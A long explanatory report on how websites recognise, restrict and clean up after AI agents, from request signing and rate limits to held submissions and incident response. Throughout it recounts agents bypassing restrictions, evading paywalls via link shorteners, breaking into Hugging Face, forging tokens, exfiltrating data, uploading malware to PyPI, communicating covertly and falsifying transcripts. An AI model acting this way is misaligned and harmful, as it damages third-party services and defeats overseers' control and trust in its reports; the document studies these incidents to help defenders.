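Someone who obtains a signed request can send it again, which is called a replay. Encryption hides the request from most outsiders, but a proxy that handles it could keep a copy. The expiry time limits how long the copy works, and the draft recommends no more than 24 hours.

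The signed parts of a request limit how someone could reuse a copied signature. The draft requires only that the signature cover the website's name and the location of the key. A signature that covers nothing else is valid for any page and any form contents on that site until it expires. Someone could copy the signature from an agent's harmless visit to the permit office's home page and attach it to a false application.

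Signing the method, path and digest prevents this, but the draft leaves all three optional. Most automated requests only read pages, and a compulsory digest would force every agent to hold a request's contents in memory before sending them. Leaving these fields optional is reasonable for crawlers, but the minimum signature offers too little protection for form submissions, which can do more harm.

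Even with the full signature in the example, an exact copy of the request could arrive 30 seconds later and create a second application. To prevent that, the agent can include a nonce, a random single-use value, and the office can reject any value it has already seen. The office then has to store the values until the signatures expire. It can also refuse a request with a weak or missing signature and ask for a signature that includes a nonce.

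A stolen private key is more serious, since the thief can sign new requests. The company can remove the matching public key from its directory, but services will keep accepting it until they refresh their copies. The directory in the draft's example lets them keep a copy for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever signed those parts of the request controls a key published at a particular web address. The permit office can then recognise the same party next time and set a policy for it. Meunier and Major say that a signature does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Anyone can publish a key, and a company with a bad record can start again at another address.

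The signature wouldn't show that the events firm had only asked what the fee was. It also doesn't prove that an AI model took part. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too.

The signature also doesn't identify the run. A developer may sign every customer's requests with the same key, so if a service blocks the key's address because of one bad run, it shuts out all those customers. The draft suggests separate keys for separate agents, but that would mean one key per product rather than one per task.

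Signatures would probably have helped less in the 2026 break-ins than this suggests. The software that sends an agent's ordinary requests adds the signature. An agent that escapes a sandbox, or writes a script to attack a server, may bypass that software and send unsigned requests. In the Philadelphia case, where the agent was supposed to be on the live internet, a signature could have shown the police department which company to call, but only if somebody had noticed the tip.

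### Agent IDs

In January 2025, Chan and colleagues proposed a more specific form of identification: an agent ID, which is a record attached to one user's instance of an agent. The ID could include certificates stating, for example, which tools the instance can use and how much autonomy it is allowed. A separate process, identity binding, would link the instance to a person or company that can be held responsible for it.

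With such an ID, the permit office could accept a form from an instance authorised to file applications and refuse one from an instance authorised only to look up fees. The office would have to trust whoever issues the certificate, because otherwise an agent could vouch for itself. The firm would also have to set the limit in advance, which a firm that only wants to know a fee may not think to do.

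Most signatures adopted since then identify only the company behind an agent. OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard had implemented signatures for agent traffic by January 2026, according to Srinivasan. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a public file in which whoever signs for an agent describes its purpose, expected request rate and keys. The file would help a service set a policy, but it describes the agent in general rather than one user's instance.

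With Web Bot Auth, an agent can also add a header stating its intent, or presumably a run number, and include it in the signature. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (June 2026) proposes signed headers for the agent's identity, the user it represents and its intent, which suggests that services had no common format for this information at the time. The draft by Meunier and Major leaves delegation (proof that a user authorised an agent to act) to a separate specification.

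Identification may be further along in payments. Srinivasan describes x402, a payment protocol in which an agent proves control of a digital wallet so that a service can see which user authorised a purchase. The protocol had processed more than 75 million transactions by December 2025, but the version with the identity check came out only that month, so the total doesn't show how many agents have identified themselves this way. A wallet also identifies whoever controls it rather than a particular run of the agent.

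### How much agent traffic is signed

There appears to be no public figure for the share of agent traffic that carries a signature. Cloudflare is well placed to measure it, since more than 20% of the web uses its network. The company's 2026 review, *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear), reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but not how much of it is signed. That figure also includes crawlers and other bots that are not AI agents.

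Counts of products give a rough idea of the share of requests that are signed. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only one of its 30 products, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. The share of signed requests could be far higher than one in 30 if ChatGPT Agent accounts for much of the traffic, or lower, because a company that supports signatures may not sign every request. *FP-Agent* lists four of its seven agents as not taking part in Web Bot Auth: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. OpenAI therefore signed requests from ChatGPT Agent but not from Atlas.

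### Agents that are hard to recognise

An agent in the user's own browser can be almost impossible to detect by name or address, because it sends requests from the user's home or office connection under the name of an ordinary browser. If the user is logged in, the agent probably shares the session. *FP-Agent* found that the browser traits of such agents mostly reflected the computer they ran on. The service must then rely on behaviour, which is harder to interpret if, for example, a person completes the first page of a permit form and asks the agent to finish the second.

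*FP-Agent* also found that six of the seven agents still completed their tasks with Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots turned on. Cloudflare completely stopped only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots. Cloudflare also blocked requests named "ClaudeBot" and "Perplexity-User", but these came from the companies' servers, and Claude and Comet continued their tasks in the local browser. A site owner who looked at the log might have concluded that the block was working.

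Signing is also awkward for these local agents. A company can't safely put its private key on every customer's computer, because a customer could extract it and sign anything. It could give each installation its own key, but that key would identify the customer's computer to every site the agent visits.

Other agents reach a service through a third party, such as a company that rents out cloud browsers. The service may then see only the browser company's address and signature, which many unrelated agents share. The draft allows both the agent and the browser company to sign, with the company's signature also covering the agent's. This proves that the company forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the company to forward it. A proxy that rewrites the page's path or another signed part of the request breaks the original signature, even if the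 change isn't malicious.

No signature scheme can identify an agent whose deployer doesn't want to be recognised. People's browsers don't sign their requests either, so an unsigned permit form could come from a resident, an old crawler or a self-hosted agent. Meunier and Major conclude that a missing signature is no evidence about the sender. A service can therefore use signatures to admit known agents, but it has to rely on fingerprints to find the others.

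### The privacy objection

Identification schemes for agents could make the web less private for everyone. If enough services refuse unsigned requests, people may have to identify themselves too, and a permanent identifier would let services link one person's visits to a clinic, a union and a permit office. Srinivasan also warns that if only agents approved by a handful of identity providers can use the web, those providers become a cartel, and hobbyists and open-source developers may not be able to afford compliance.

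Meunier and Major accept that signing reduces anonymity, and state that their protocol is the wrong choice for an agent meant to avoid identification. To limit the loss of anonymity, they propose identifying the company or the agent's role instead of the person using the agent, and changing keys regularly. They write that the protocol gives services no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. But the protocol can't stop services from doing so, and a service overwhelmed by bots would have a strong reason to.

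Chan and colleagues distinguish between linking an agent to a person and publishing that person's name. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone needs it for legal action, much as a vehicle registry connects a licence plate to a driver. Or the agent could prove only that some real person is responsible for it. Either arrangement would let the permit office pursue a complaint without learning every visitor's identity, though the intermediary's records would be sensitive and need protection from theft and misuse.

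Recognising agents by their behaviour instead of by signatures also reduces privacy, because a service has to record how all its visitors type and move the mouse, including those who never use an agent. Kang and colleagues cite earlier research in which behavioural fingerprinting reduced users' anonymity by 78% to 85% within the first minute of a browsing session. Voluntary signatures at least put the burden of identification on the agent's company. Srinivasan suggests simple registration and exemptions for small developers, and wants competition authorities to watch how large platforms use the system.

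## What a service can do while a request is open

When the events firm's form arrives, the permit office can still refuse it, slow the sender down, ask for something first, or accept the form but hold off on acting on it. Several of these work even if the office never learns that an agent sent the form.

### Robots.txt only states a preference

A site's robots.txt file lists the pages that its owner wants automated visitors to avoid. Longreads' *The text file that runs the internet* (2024) calls it a 30-year-old "gentleperson's agreement". The permit office's file might contain two lines:

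```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /street-closure
```

The asterisk means the rule applies to every program, and the second line is a request not to fetch the street-closure page. A crawler that complies reads the file first and skips the page, but the server doesn't enforce the request, so a program that ignores the file still gets the page.

Most fetchers that a user triggers ignore robots.txt. Their developers regard the user as the visitor and the program as a kind of browser, and nobody expects a browser to consult the file. That argument is fair when someone wants a page summarised, but it means the file has little effect on the agents most likely to submit a form. Its rules also can't distinguish between actions at the same address. If the office's information page and its form share an address, the rules can't allow agents to read the page but disallow submitting the form.

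Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey of 11,100 landing pages by a company that sells web-scraping tools, found that 12.7% of sites name AI crawlers in a "disallow" rule and another 27.2% disallow all bots. Only 1.8% explicitly welcome AI crawlers. About 40% of sites therefore have rules against AI crawlers, while Chen and colleagues found that about 21% of popular sites refused a request named "ChatGPT-User". The samples and the bots differ, but many sites evidently don't enforce their rules.

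*More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only approved ones. The Wall Street Journal followed in November, according to *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots* (Deck, 2026). A list of approved bots also covers new bots that a list of banned names would miss, but in robots.txt either list is only a request.

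### Refusing the request

The measures that do act on a request need different information and burden different people. The times in this table are rough.

| Measure | What the service must know | Time to decide | Whom it wrongly stops or delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | That it doesn't want this sender or this content | Milliseconds | People it mistakes for agents, and customers whose agents behave well |
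| Rate limit | Which requests to count together | Milliseconds | People who share a network address |
| Challenge | That a visitor looks suspicious | Seconds | People who fail the test, and agents the service has invited |
| Login | Which account is acting | Milliseconds, once logged in | People without an account |
| Fresh confirmation | How to reach the person behind the request | Minutes or hours | People who miss the message |
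| Charge | That someone has paid | Seconds | People who can't or won't pay |
| Restricted credential | What the credential allows | Milliseconds | Users who wanted their agent to do more |
| Held effect | Which actions could do harm | Milliseconds to hold, hours to review | Nobody for good, but every applicant waits |

The gateway refuses the permit form by returning an error, usually HTTP status code 403, and not forwarding the form to the office's server. If the office wants to refuse only agents, this works no better than its method of recognising them. The gateway can also refuse a form because of its contents, such as an event date in the past, without knowing anything about the sender. However, an agent may fill in an unwanted application correctly, and a check of the contents would not stop it.

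Sites sometimes refuse an agent's request because they mistake the agent for a scraper, a program that copies content in bulk. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists such mistakes alongside deliberate blocks and security measures.

The person using the agent often can't tell why a request failed. *The limits of Claude's web access* (Saxton, 2026) describes two days of small, informal tests with Claude Code in September. CNN's site answered Claude with status 451, "unavailable for legal reasons", but sent the normal page in response to an ordinary request. Booking.com's page came back blank. Reddit and the BBC never received a request, because Anthropic's blocklist stopped it first. A user who saw only that the agent had failed might blame the BBC for Anthropic's block.

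### Limiting the rate

Many services limit rates with a rule called the token bucket. (These tokens are just counters, unrelated to the tokens of text that a model reads.) Each visitor has a bucket that holds a fixed number of tokens. Every request uses up one token, and the service adds new ones at a steady rate until the bucket is full. When a request arrives, the service works out how many tokens the visitor has:

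tokens now = min(capacity, tokens after the last request + refill rate × seconds since then)

If there is at least one token, the request goes through. Otherwise the service refuses it, typically with status 429, "too many requests".

Suppose a bucket holds 10 tokens and gains 1 a second, and an agent sends 5 requests a second. The bucket loses a net 4 tokens a second, so it is empty after 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5 seconds, when about 12 requests have gone through. After that, only one request in five succeeds. Over a full minute, the service handles about 70 of the agent's 300 requests, using the 10 tokens in the bucket at the start and the 60 added during the minute.

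A bucket this small should count only requests for pages or forms. One web page can trigger dozens of requests for images and scripts, so if those counted too, a single person would empty the bucket by opening the home page. If the service counts by network address, everyone in an office building may share one bucket, while a large group of agents using separate addresses would get one bucket each. If the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that found a way to communicate had each visited a site from a separate address, they could have sent 12,000 requests at once before the limit stopped any of them.

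A rate limit protects a service against volume, such as the 18,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a German wiki, but it can't help when the first request is the harmful one, as with the events firm's form at the permit office. A single submission uses only one of the bucket's ten tokens, and an agent that files one application a minute finds the bucket full every time. Even a bucket that holds only one token lets the first form through, and if it refills once a day, it also turns away an organiser with two events to register.

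### Challenges, logins and fresh confirmation

The gateway can answer the form with a challenge, such as a puzzle or a script that examines the browser, and forward the form only after the visitor passes. Fayolle and colleagues found that some agents got past every such defence they tried. Challenges also stop agents that a business wants. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a machine-written summary of a TechCrunch report, describes human-verification prompts hindering agents at Walmart, even though Walmart is a partner of Meta, whose agent Muse shops for its users.

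A solved challenge also doesn't show that a person knows what the agent is about to do. If the agent passes the puzzle to the events firm's owner, the owner can solve it and prove that a person is present without learning that the agent is about to file an application.

A login connects a request to an account, which gives the service a history to check and somebody to contact, but it doesn't show who or what is using the account. *Scoop*, an Axios article on agents at American banks (Mills, 2026), reports that agents generally get into accounts with the customer's permission and login details. One bank executive said it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had "gone rogue".

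Logins also shut out casual visitors. Naked Capitalism's *AI Chatbots Attacks May End the Internet as We Know It* (2026) predicts that websites may soon have to make visitors prove they are human, for instance by requiring everyone to sign in. It quotes the researcher Audrey Hingle, who warns of "accelerating enclosure" as more sites restrict access. A permit office could reasonably ask applicants to log in, but requiring an account from someone who only wants to know a fee would be excessive.

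Fresh confirmation addresses the problem more directly. The office doesn't know what the firm asked its agent to do, so it holds the form and sends a message to someone at the firm who does: "You are applying to close Mill Street on 12 June. Do you want to continue?" The firm never wanted to apply, so it says no.

A service that asks an agent's owner to confirm an action must send the request somewhere the agent can't answer it. An agent that manages a firm's email could open an emailed link and confirm its own application. A fingerprint check on the owner's phone would be much harder for the agent to complete. People who get frequent requests also learn to approve them without reading, so a service should save them for actions that matter.

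### Charging, and restricting what a credential can do

A service can demand payment before it answers. HTTP has a status code for this, 402, "payment required". Yelp admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme, according to a report by the technology news site The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026).

Small charges do little to prevent misbehaviour. At one cent each, the 18,000 wiki posts would have cost OpenAI $180. An agent also spends its deployer's money, so if the events firm's agent has the company card, a fee makes the mistaken application more expensive for the firm but doesn't stop it.

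Restricted credentials are more promising. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access for agents or are moving towards it, as they already do for budgeting apps such as Quicken. Typically, the customer logs in at the bank, which then issues the agent a separate credential with a list of what it allows. The bank's server checks the list before carrying out each request. If the list allows only viewing balances, the server refuses any transfer, so the bank doesn't have to work out whether the customer asked for it, the agent misunderstood, or an attacker planted the instruction.

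This protection disappears if the agent also has the customer's password. A read-only agent also can't pay bills for customers who want it to, and it can still pass on what it has read. The permit office has a more basic problem, because anyone can submit its form without a credential. It could create business accounts with one key for looking up fees and another for filing applications, but this would restrict agents little unless the office also stopped them from using the public form.

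### Accepting the form but holding its effect

The permit office can accept every application but hold it for review before it takes effect. Its program checks the form, puts it in a separate queue and answers with status 202 and the message "received, pending review". It doesn't yet create a permit record, charge a card, publish a notice or tell the police that a street will be closed. Later a clerk releases the form or discards it. If the program queues the form but emails the police immediately, it has delayed only some of the effects.

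This works against a single, correctly completed form from a sender the office can't identify, which a rate limit wouldn't stop. The spam check on Philadelphia's police website was similar, and it kept the false murder tip from reaching detectives.

A hold also makes slow warnings useful. OpenAI's alert and review can take an hour, which is too slow for a form that takes effect in one second. If the office holds forms for 24 hours, the developer still has about 23 hours to ask the office to discard the form. A one-day hold wouldn't have helped with most of the 2026 incidents, though, because developers took weeks or months to find them.

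An office that receives 100 applications a day and spends three minutes reviewing each one needs five hours of a clerk's time every day. It could instead tell applicants about each form and release it automatically after a day unless they cancel. Or it could review only forms that look automated, since a false alarm would delay an applicant by only a day.

Some requests can't wait, such as an order for tickets that will sell out in minutes. Requests to read data are harder to handle, because a service can delay sending the data but can't take it back afterward. Holding requests for review also depends on the agent using the form as intended. The agent in the Medicare incident ran commands directly on the server, so they would never have reached a review queue for forms.

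### Separate channels and interfaces for agents

The measures so far mostly fit agents into websites built for people. Chan and colleagues propose agent channels, which would separate agents' traffic from other traffic. The permit office could give agents their own address, with its own rate limit and review queue. During an incident, it could close that address and keep the website open to residents.

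Developers would need a reason to use a channel for agents. If it is slower than the public site, or costs money while the public site is free, they will probably keep sending agents to the public one. The channel would also do little about an agent that has escaped from a sandbox, because such an agent is unlikely to look for it.

An interface built for agents can also separate actions that a web page combines. It offers a list of operations, each with defined inputs and results. The permit office might offer two, "look up a fee" and "file an application". An agent that calls the first can't create an application by accident, because that operation doesn't write to the permit database. The office could also publish its fees on an ordinary page, which would cost much less than an interface and help residents as well.

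Retailers have moved fastest here. The Verge reports that Meta has arranged for Muse to shop at Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, among others, and that Shopify has opened its network of online shops to agents. According to ClawBeat, Meta, Walmart, Stripe and other companies have begun developing an open standard for how agents communicate with businesses. A city office doesn't expect to earn money from agents' purchases, as these companies do, so it will probably adopt such a standard only if its software supplier includes it.

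### How services responded in autumn 2026

Many large services refused access to AI agents. The Verge reported on 17 October that websites were blocking them. Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets for its customers. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed that they were keeping agents out of customers' accounts because of security concerns. Amazon blocked Muse and said that its "continued access" violated site policies. Users of xAI's Grok, OpenAI's Dots and the agent from the startup Instinct also reported trouble on Amazon. Some users also said that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents, but a user can't easily distinguish a new policy from a technical fault.

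Five days later, Mills reported that Morgan Stanley had begun to block outside agents and that Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Her unnamed sources said that banks had found agents operating inside customers' accounts, usually with the customer's permission but against the bank's rules. They said other agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Banks still have a serious reason to be cautious, because they cannot tell whether an agent is acting with the customer's permission and a mistaken transfer can be hard to recover.

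Some services refuse agents for reasons other than security. *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, a commentary by a technology adviser (Neely, 2026), argues that businesses don't want an intermediary between them and their customers that keeps the data and takes part of the profit. On this view, Yelp's rule is a way to charge for access. The number of sites that refuse agents is therefore a poor measure of how much harm agents have done.

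People whose agents behaved well lost some of what they had been promised. They had to book their own flights and do their own shopping on Amazon, and some lost access that had worked before. According to Neely's summary, Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a business that turns away a personal agent also turns away the customer using it. None of these reports gives figures for failed tasks or lost sales, so the overall effect is unknown.

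A service that blocks agents by default can turn away customers or donations without anyone having decided to. Digital Matters' *AI Shopping Agents Are Getting Blocked* (2026), a post on a small marketing blog, warns nonprofits that Cloudflare's new default settings block shopping agents and advises them to check their donation and checkout pages.

Blocking automated access also hurts people other than shoppers. In June, Tori Noble argued on the site Techdirt that journalists, researchers, archives and price-comparison tools depend on automated access to public pages. Noble accepts that AI bots can strain websites or take them offline. But a site that blocks all automation to avoid that strain also blocks researchers checking it for discrimination.

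### When a refusal sends the agent elsewhere

The main objection to refusing agents is that a refused agent may look for another way to finish its task, which may do more harm than the original request. A person who gets an error from the permit office, by contrast, will probably phone the office.

Some products, by design, switch to another route when one is blocked. In *FP-Agent*'s tests, Claude and Comet continued in the user's own browser after Cloudflare blocked their companies' servers.

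Anthropic's report of 9 October describes cases that nobody designed. In one category, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that a site kept behind an access token or a fee. In another, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, the program it uses to load pages.

A case in Georgia probably belongs in the first category. Anthropic confirmed in late October that Claude had obtained vote totals from a state website without paying the usual fee, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026). Claude was collecting public data for an internal statistics project, and nobody had asked it to avoid the fee. Anthropic said that Claude had not touched individual voter records or the registration system. The direct harm was therefore small, but the case still shows that fees and refusals protect data only if every route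 to the data enforces them.

Claude used link shorteners run by other people to get around a restriction Anthropic had set. The operator of one shortener contacted Anthropic (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). A block can thus move an agent's traffic to somebody who had no part in the task.

How often this happens is unclear. Rijo points out that Anthropic gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. The company was also searching for unintended actions, so its results would not have included runs in which Claude met a refusal and stopped. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for another model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists "restriction circumvention" in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). If a task took 200 completions, each with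 an independent 0.01% risk, about 2% of tasks would include a workaround. The true share could be lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit, or higher, since monitors miss some cases. The share of refusals that lead to a workaround would be more useful to a service operator, but Anthropic doesn't report it.

The objection doesn't justify accepting a harmful form. Refusing the form stops it, and if the agent tries the same site again, the office can refuse that request too, as long as it guards every route equally. The objection is stronger when the agent next tries someone else's website, because the permit office neither sees the harm there nor suffers it.

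This is also a reason to hold a form rather than refuse it. If the office answers "received, pending review" and includes the fee, the agent has what it came for and little reason to try anything else. The office can then discard the application if the firm doesn't confirm it.

### Whether agents obey a clear refusal

Many refusals are unclear. A blank page or a generic error looks like a fault. Developers want agents to get past faults, so an agent that tries again may be doing what its training rewarded. A plain statement that the site doesn't permit access is harder to mistake for a fault.

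The best evidence that wording matters comes from Anthropic's reruns of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident. A notice from the site partly restrained the model, while a direct message that access was prohibited restrained it completely. A website can post such a notice, but it can't give the model instructions with the developer's authority.

Models also differ in how they respond to refusals. Claude Mythos 5 was more persistent than Opus 4.7 after denials from auto mode. Newer models may respond better. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that the rate of severely harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations fell from 82% to about a third, though the simulations measured harmful actions in general, not responses to refusals.

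All of these models were doing hacking exercises, where their assignment was to break into things. An agent that is only looking up a street-closure fee has much less reason to disregard a notice, so the results may understate how well notices work in ordinary use. No public experiment appears to have tested differently worded refusals on ordinary websites. Such an experiment would be easy to run, and service operators would learn more from it than from any of the reruns.

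Developers train agents to distrust instructions in web pages, as a defence against prompt injection, so an agent may also distrust a site's notice saying "Do not submit this form". An agent could sensibly accept a site's statements about access to that site and distrust its instructions about anything else. But on a page where strangers can post comments, the agent might not be able to tell who wrote the notice.

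A refusal would probably work better if it gave the agent an acceptable way to finish, much as an exit command helped Anthropic's research model give up. The permit office could answer, "This office does not accept applications from AI agents. Our fees page lists the cost of a street closure." The firm's agent could then read the fee and report back.

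## How a service limits the damage after a request has been served

Suppose the permit office has no review queue and acts on every form immediately. By a second after noon, it has saved the events firm's unwanted application to its database, charged the firm's card, and emailed the police about a street closure. The office can still reverse most of this, but the order matters because some repairs destroy evidence that later ones depend on.

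### Save the evidence, then cut off access

The office should first copy its logs to a place where the agent can't reach them and they won't be routinely deleted. It needs the gateway's log as well as the application's, because the application may have recorded the gateway's address instead of the sender's. It also needs a list of the changes each request made to the database, so that a clerk knows which records to cancel.

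A clean-up can also remove a problem before anyone has understood it. In early July, OpenAI's agents overloaded a company server that supplied them with software packages. Staff took the server offline and preserved its storage, according to OpenAI's technical report. Rebuilding the server also wiped a message board that the agents had set up there. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the outage hadn't realized the board existed, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

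The service's logs are useful to the developer too, because the developer's own transcripts can be wrong. During the Hugging Face attack, some agents worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents meant to fool the test's automatic scorer, but a false entry also misleads a human investigator. An agent would have to break into the permit office's systems to falsify the office's log.

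Next, the office revokes any login, session or key that the agent used. If the agent is still active, the office can't wait for the logs to finish copying. An agent that got inside the server may have read other passwords and keys without using them yet, so the office should replace those too.

Signing keys need particular care. Many systems give a logged-in user a token, a signed statement of what that user may do, and accept any token with a valid signature. A thief with the signing key can write new tokens, so cancelling the old ones achieves little. OpenAI's agents used signing material from Hugging Face to forge a token and download a 731-megabyte private file. On 19 July, agents in another OpenAI test found a signing key that earlier agents had stolen and left on the package server, and used it to regain administrator access there.

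The office can then remove what the agent left behind. It should usually quarantine an item, taking it out of public view but keeping a copy, because a deleted item can't help an investigation. On the German wiki that OpenAI's agents filled with posts, an administrator deleted a message of 21 June in which an agent asked for Australian prescription statistics. Investigators later read a copy that someone else had preserved.

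Deleting agents' posts may not solve the problem for long while the agents are still running. Townsend (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* that the wiki's agents evaded moderation and resisted the removal of their posts. They made 18,000 posts in three months, or about 200 a day. A moderator who spent one minute on each would have needed more than three hours a day just to keep up, so the wiki needed a way to stop new posts as well as delete old ones.

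Tracing the source and contacting the developer usually take the longest. The office should start both as soon as it has saved the logs, because the developer may be able to stop an agent that the office can only lock out.

### What can be undone

| Effect of the request | What the service can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| A new record in its own database | Cancel the record | Emails and decisions based on it |
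| A payment | Refund it | Fees, or goods already on their way |
| Changed or deleted data | Restore it from a backup | Anything added since the last backup |
| A published post or package | Take it down | Copies that people have downloaded |
| A stolen password or key | Replace it | Whatever the agent did with it first |
| Private data that the agent copied | Warn the people affected | The copy |

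Restoring a whole database from a backup is a poor way to reverse one application. If the office receives 100 applications a day and discovers the mistake after five days, restoring the backup would erase about 500 genuine ones. A clerk should instead cancel the one record, refund the charge and tell the police that the street will stay open. Each of these steps reverses one effect, so the office needs a complete list of the application's effects.

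Nobody can undo the copying of data. OpenAI's agents took a 16-megabyte private archive from Hugging Face, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. Deleting the parts prevents further downloads but doesn't recover any copies already downloaded.

The service can ask the developer to delete whatever the agent brought back, an option it would not have with a criminal. It would have to trust the developer to find every copy, including those in transcripts, and the developer may need to keep some of them as evidence.

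### The malicious package on PyPI

In the PyPI case, the registry quickly repaired its own part of the damage but had no control over the rest. Claude Mythos 5 was doing a hacking exercise when it found a document telling a fictional company's new programmers to install a package that didn't exist. To get the company's systems to install malicious code, it opened an account with a free email provider, used that account to register with PyPI, and uploaded a malicious package under the missing package's name.

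PyPI automatically removed the package after about an hour, long before Anthropic found the run in its transcript search. PyPI had only a new account and a piece of malware, which would have looked much the same if a person had uploaded it. Anthropic's transcript recorded the purpose of the package and what the model did with the results, but nobody at the company was watching during the run.

Removing the package couldn't help the 15 systems that had already run it, because a registry can't uninstall anything from other people's computers. The registry may have the addresses of the computers that downloaded the file, but those often don't show whom to warn.

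One of the 15 was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The scanner apparently treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get further into the company's systems. Taking the package down did not disable those credentials. Only the security company could replace them and check what Claude had accessed with them, and to do that it had to know they had been stolen.

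Running suspicious code is a normal part of what the company's scanner does, but a machine that runs strangers' code shouldn't hold credentials that work anywhere else. If the scanner's machine had held none, there would have been nothing on it worth stealing when it ran the package.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI each had half of the evidence

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through its security data, and it detected the break-in from a combination of signals in that data. The agents had got in by uploading a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run the agents' code when processing it.

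| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents take over servers; the company locks out the last of them on the 13th | Its tests continue |
| 16 | Announces the intrusion | |
| 17 | Receives an enquiry from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | | An alert reveals suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Connects its agents to the intrusion |
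| 21 | | Announces its involvement |

Hugging Face's response followed roughly the order above. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also checked the software it distributes and found no tampering. Its staff then had to interpret more than 17,000 recorded events.

Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model itself also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. A service that expects to investigate agents this way should choose and test a model it can run itself before it needs one.

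The logs showed what the intruder had done but not whose agent it was. OpenAI had the transcripts but didn't know they described a break-in at Hugging Face.

OpenAI linked its own alert to the attack on Hugging Face almost by accident. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, reports that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

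The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* states that OpenAI and Hugging Face didn't communicate until around 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had brought in the FBI. OpenAI's report dates its first enquiry to 17 July. The accounts may differ because OpenAI was asking as a customer about its own data. For three days the companies were in contact and held matching clues, but apparently neither shared the details that would have revealed the match.

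Hugging Face's defences were only part of the reason the attack ended. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against the company fell sharply on 12 July, when many agent runs finished, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The agents had also found little that helped them with their tests. Some agents continued into 13 July and changed a private code repository, so Hugging Face still had to remove them. OpenAI didn't begin stopping the evaluation until 19 July.

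If Hugging Face's announcement had included the server name and storage account from its logs, OpenAI might have recognised them three or four days sooner. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could have protected OpenAI, whose own network agents went on attacking between 13 and 19 July. On the 19th, they gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Sending the details privately to large AI developers might have been safer than posting them publicly.

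### What outsiders found in public records

Outside researchers had neither company's logs, but agents that use public websites leave public traces. After Reuters reported on the German wiki in early September, volunteers searched the web for similar messages and kept finding new sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The security firm Zenity Labs searched public information and found about 1,000 more messages on four other services, which it describes in *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents*.

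Reuters then compared the findings of six independent groups of investigators with data it had reviewed itself. Satter and Seetharaman, in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, concluded that OpenAI's agents had communicated through more than ten previously undisclosed websites. They describe the behaviour as short of hacking and in some ways closer to spam, and report that OpenAI kept it quiet for months. Nolan (2026) gave a similar count the same day in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*.

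Other researchers looked for attempts to get data. An agent that can't open a website directly can ask a third party to open it. For example, it can give the site's URL to urlquery.net, a service that people normally use to check websites for malware. The service loads the page, and the agent reads the result. The site's log then contains the scanning service's IP address instead of the developer's, but the scanning service may keep a public record of the visit.

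Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, used such records in two reports. The first found that agents had probed data providers for flaws during routine tasks, according to *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026). The second, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches and saves a page on request. It found aggressive probing of many US government sites and two crude, unsuccessful hacking attempts, one on a US Department of Education site and the other on Canada's national library and archives. These records showed no case in which an agent obtained information that wasn't already public.

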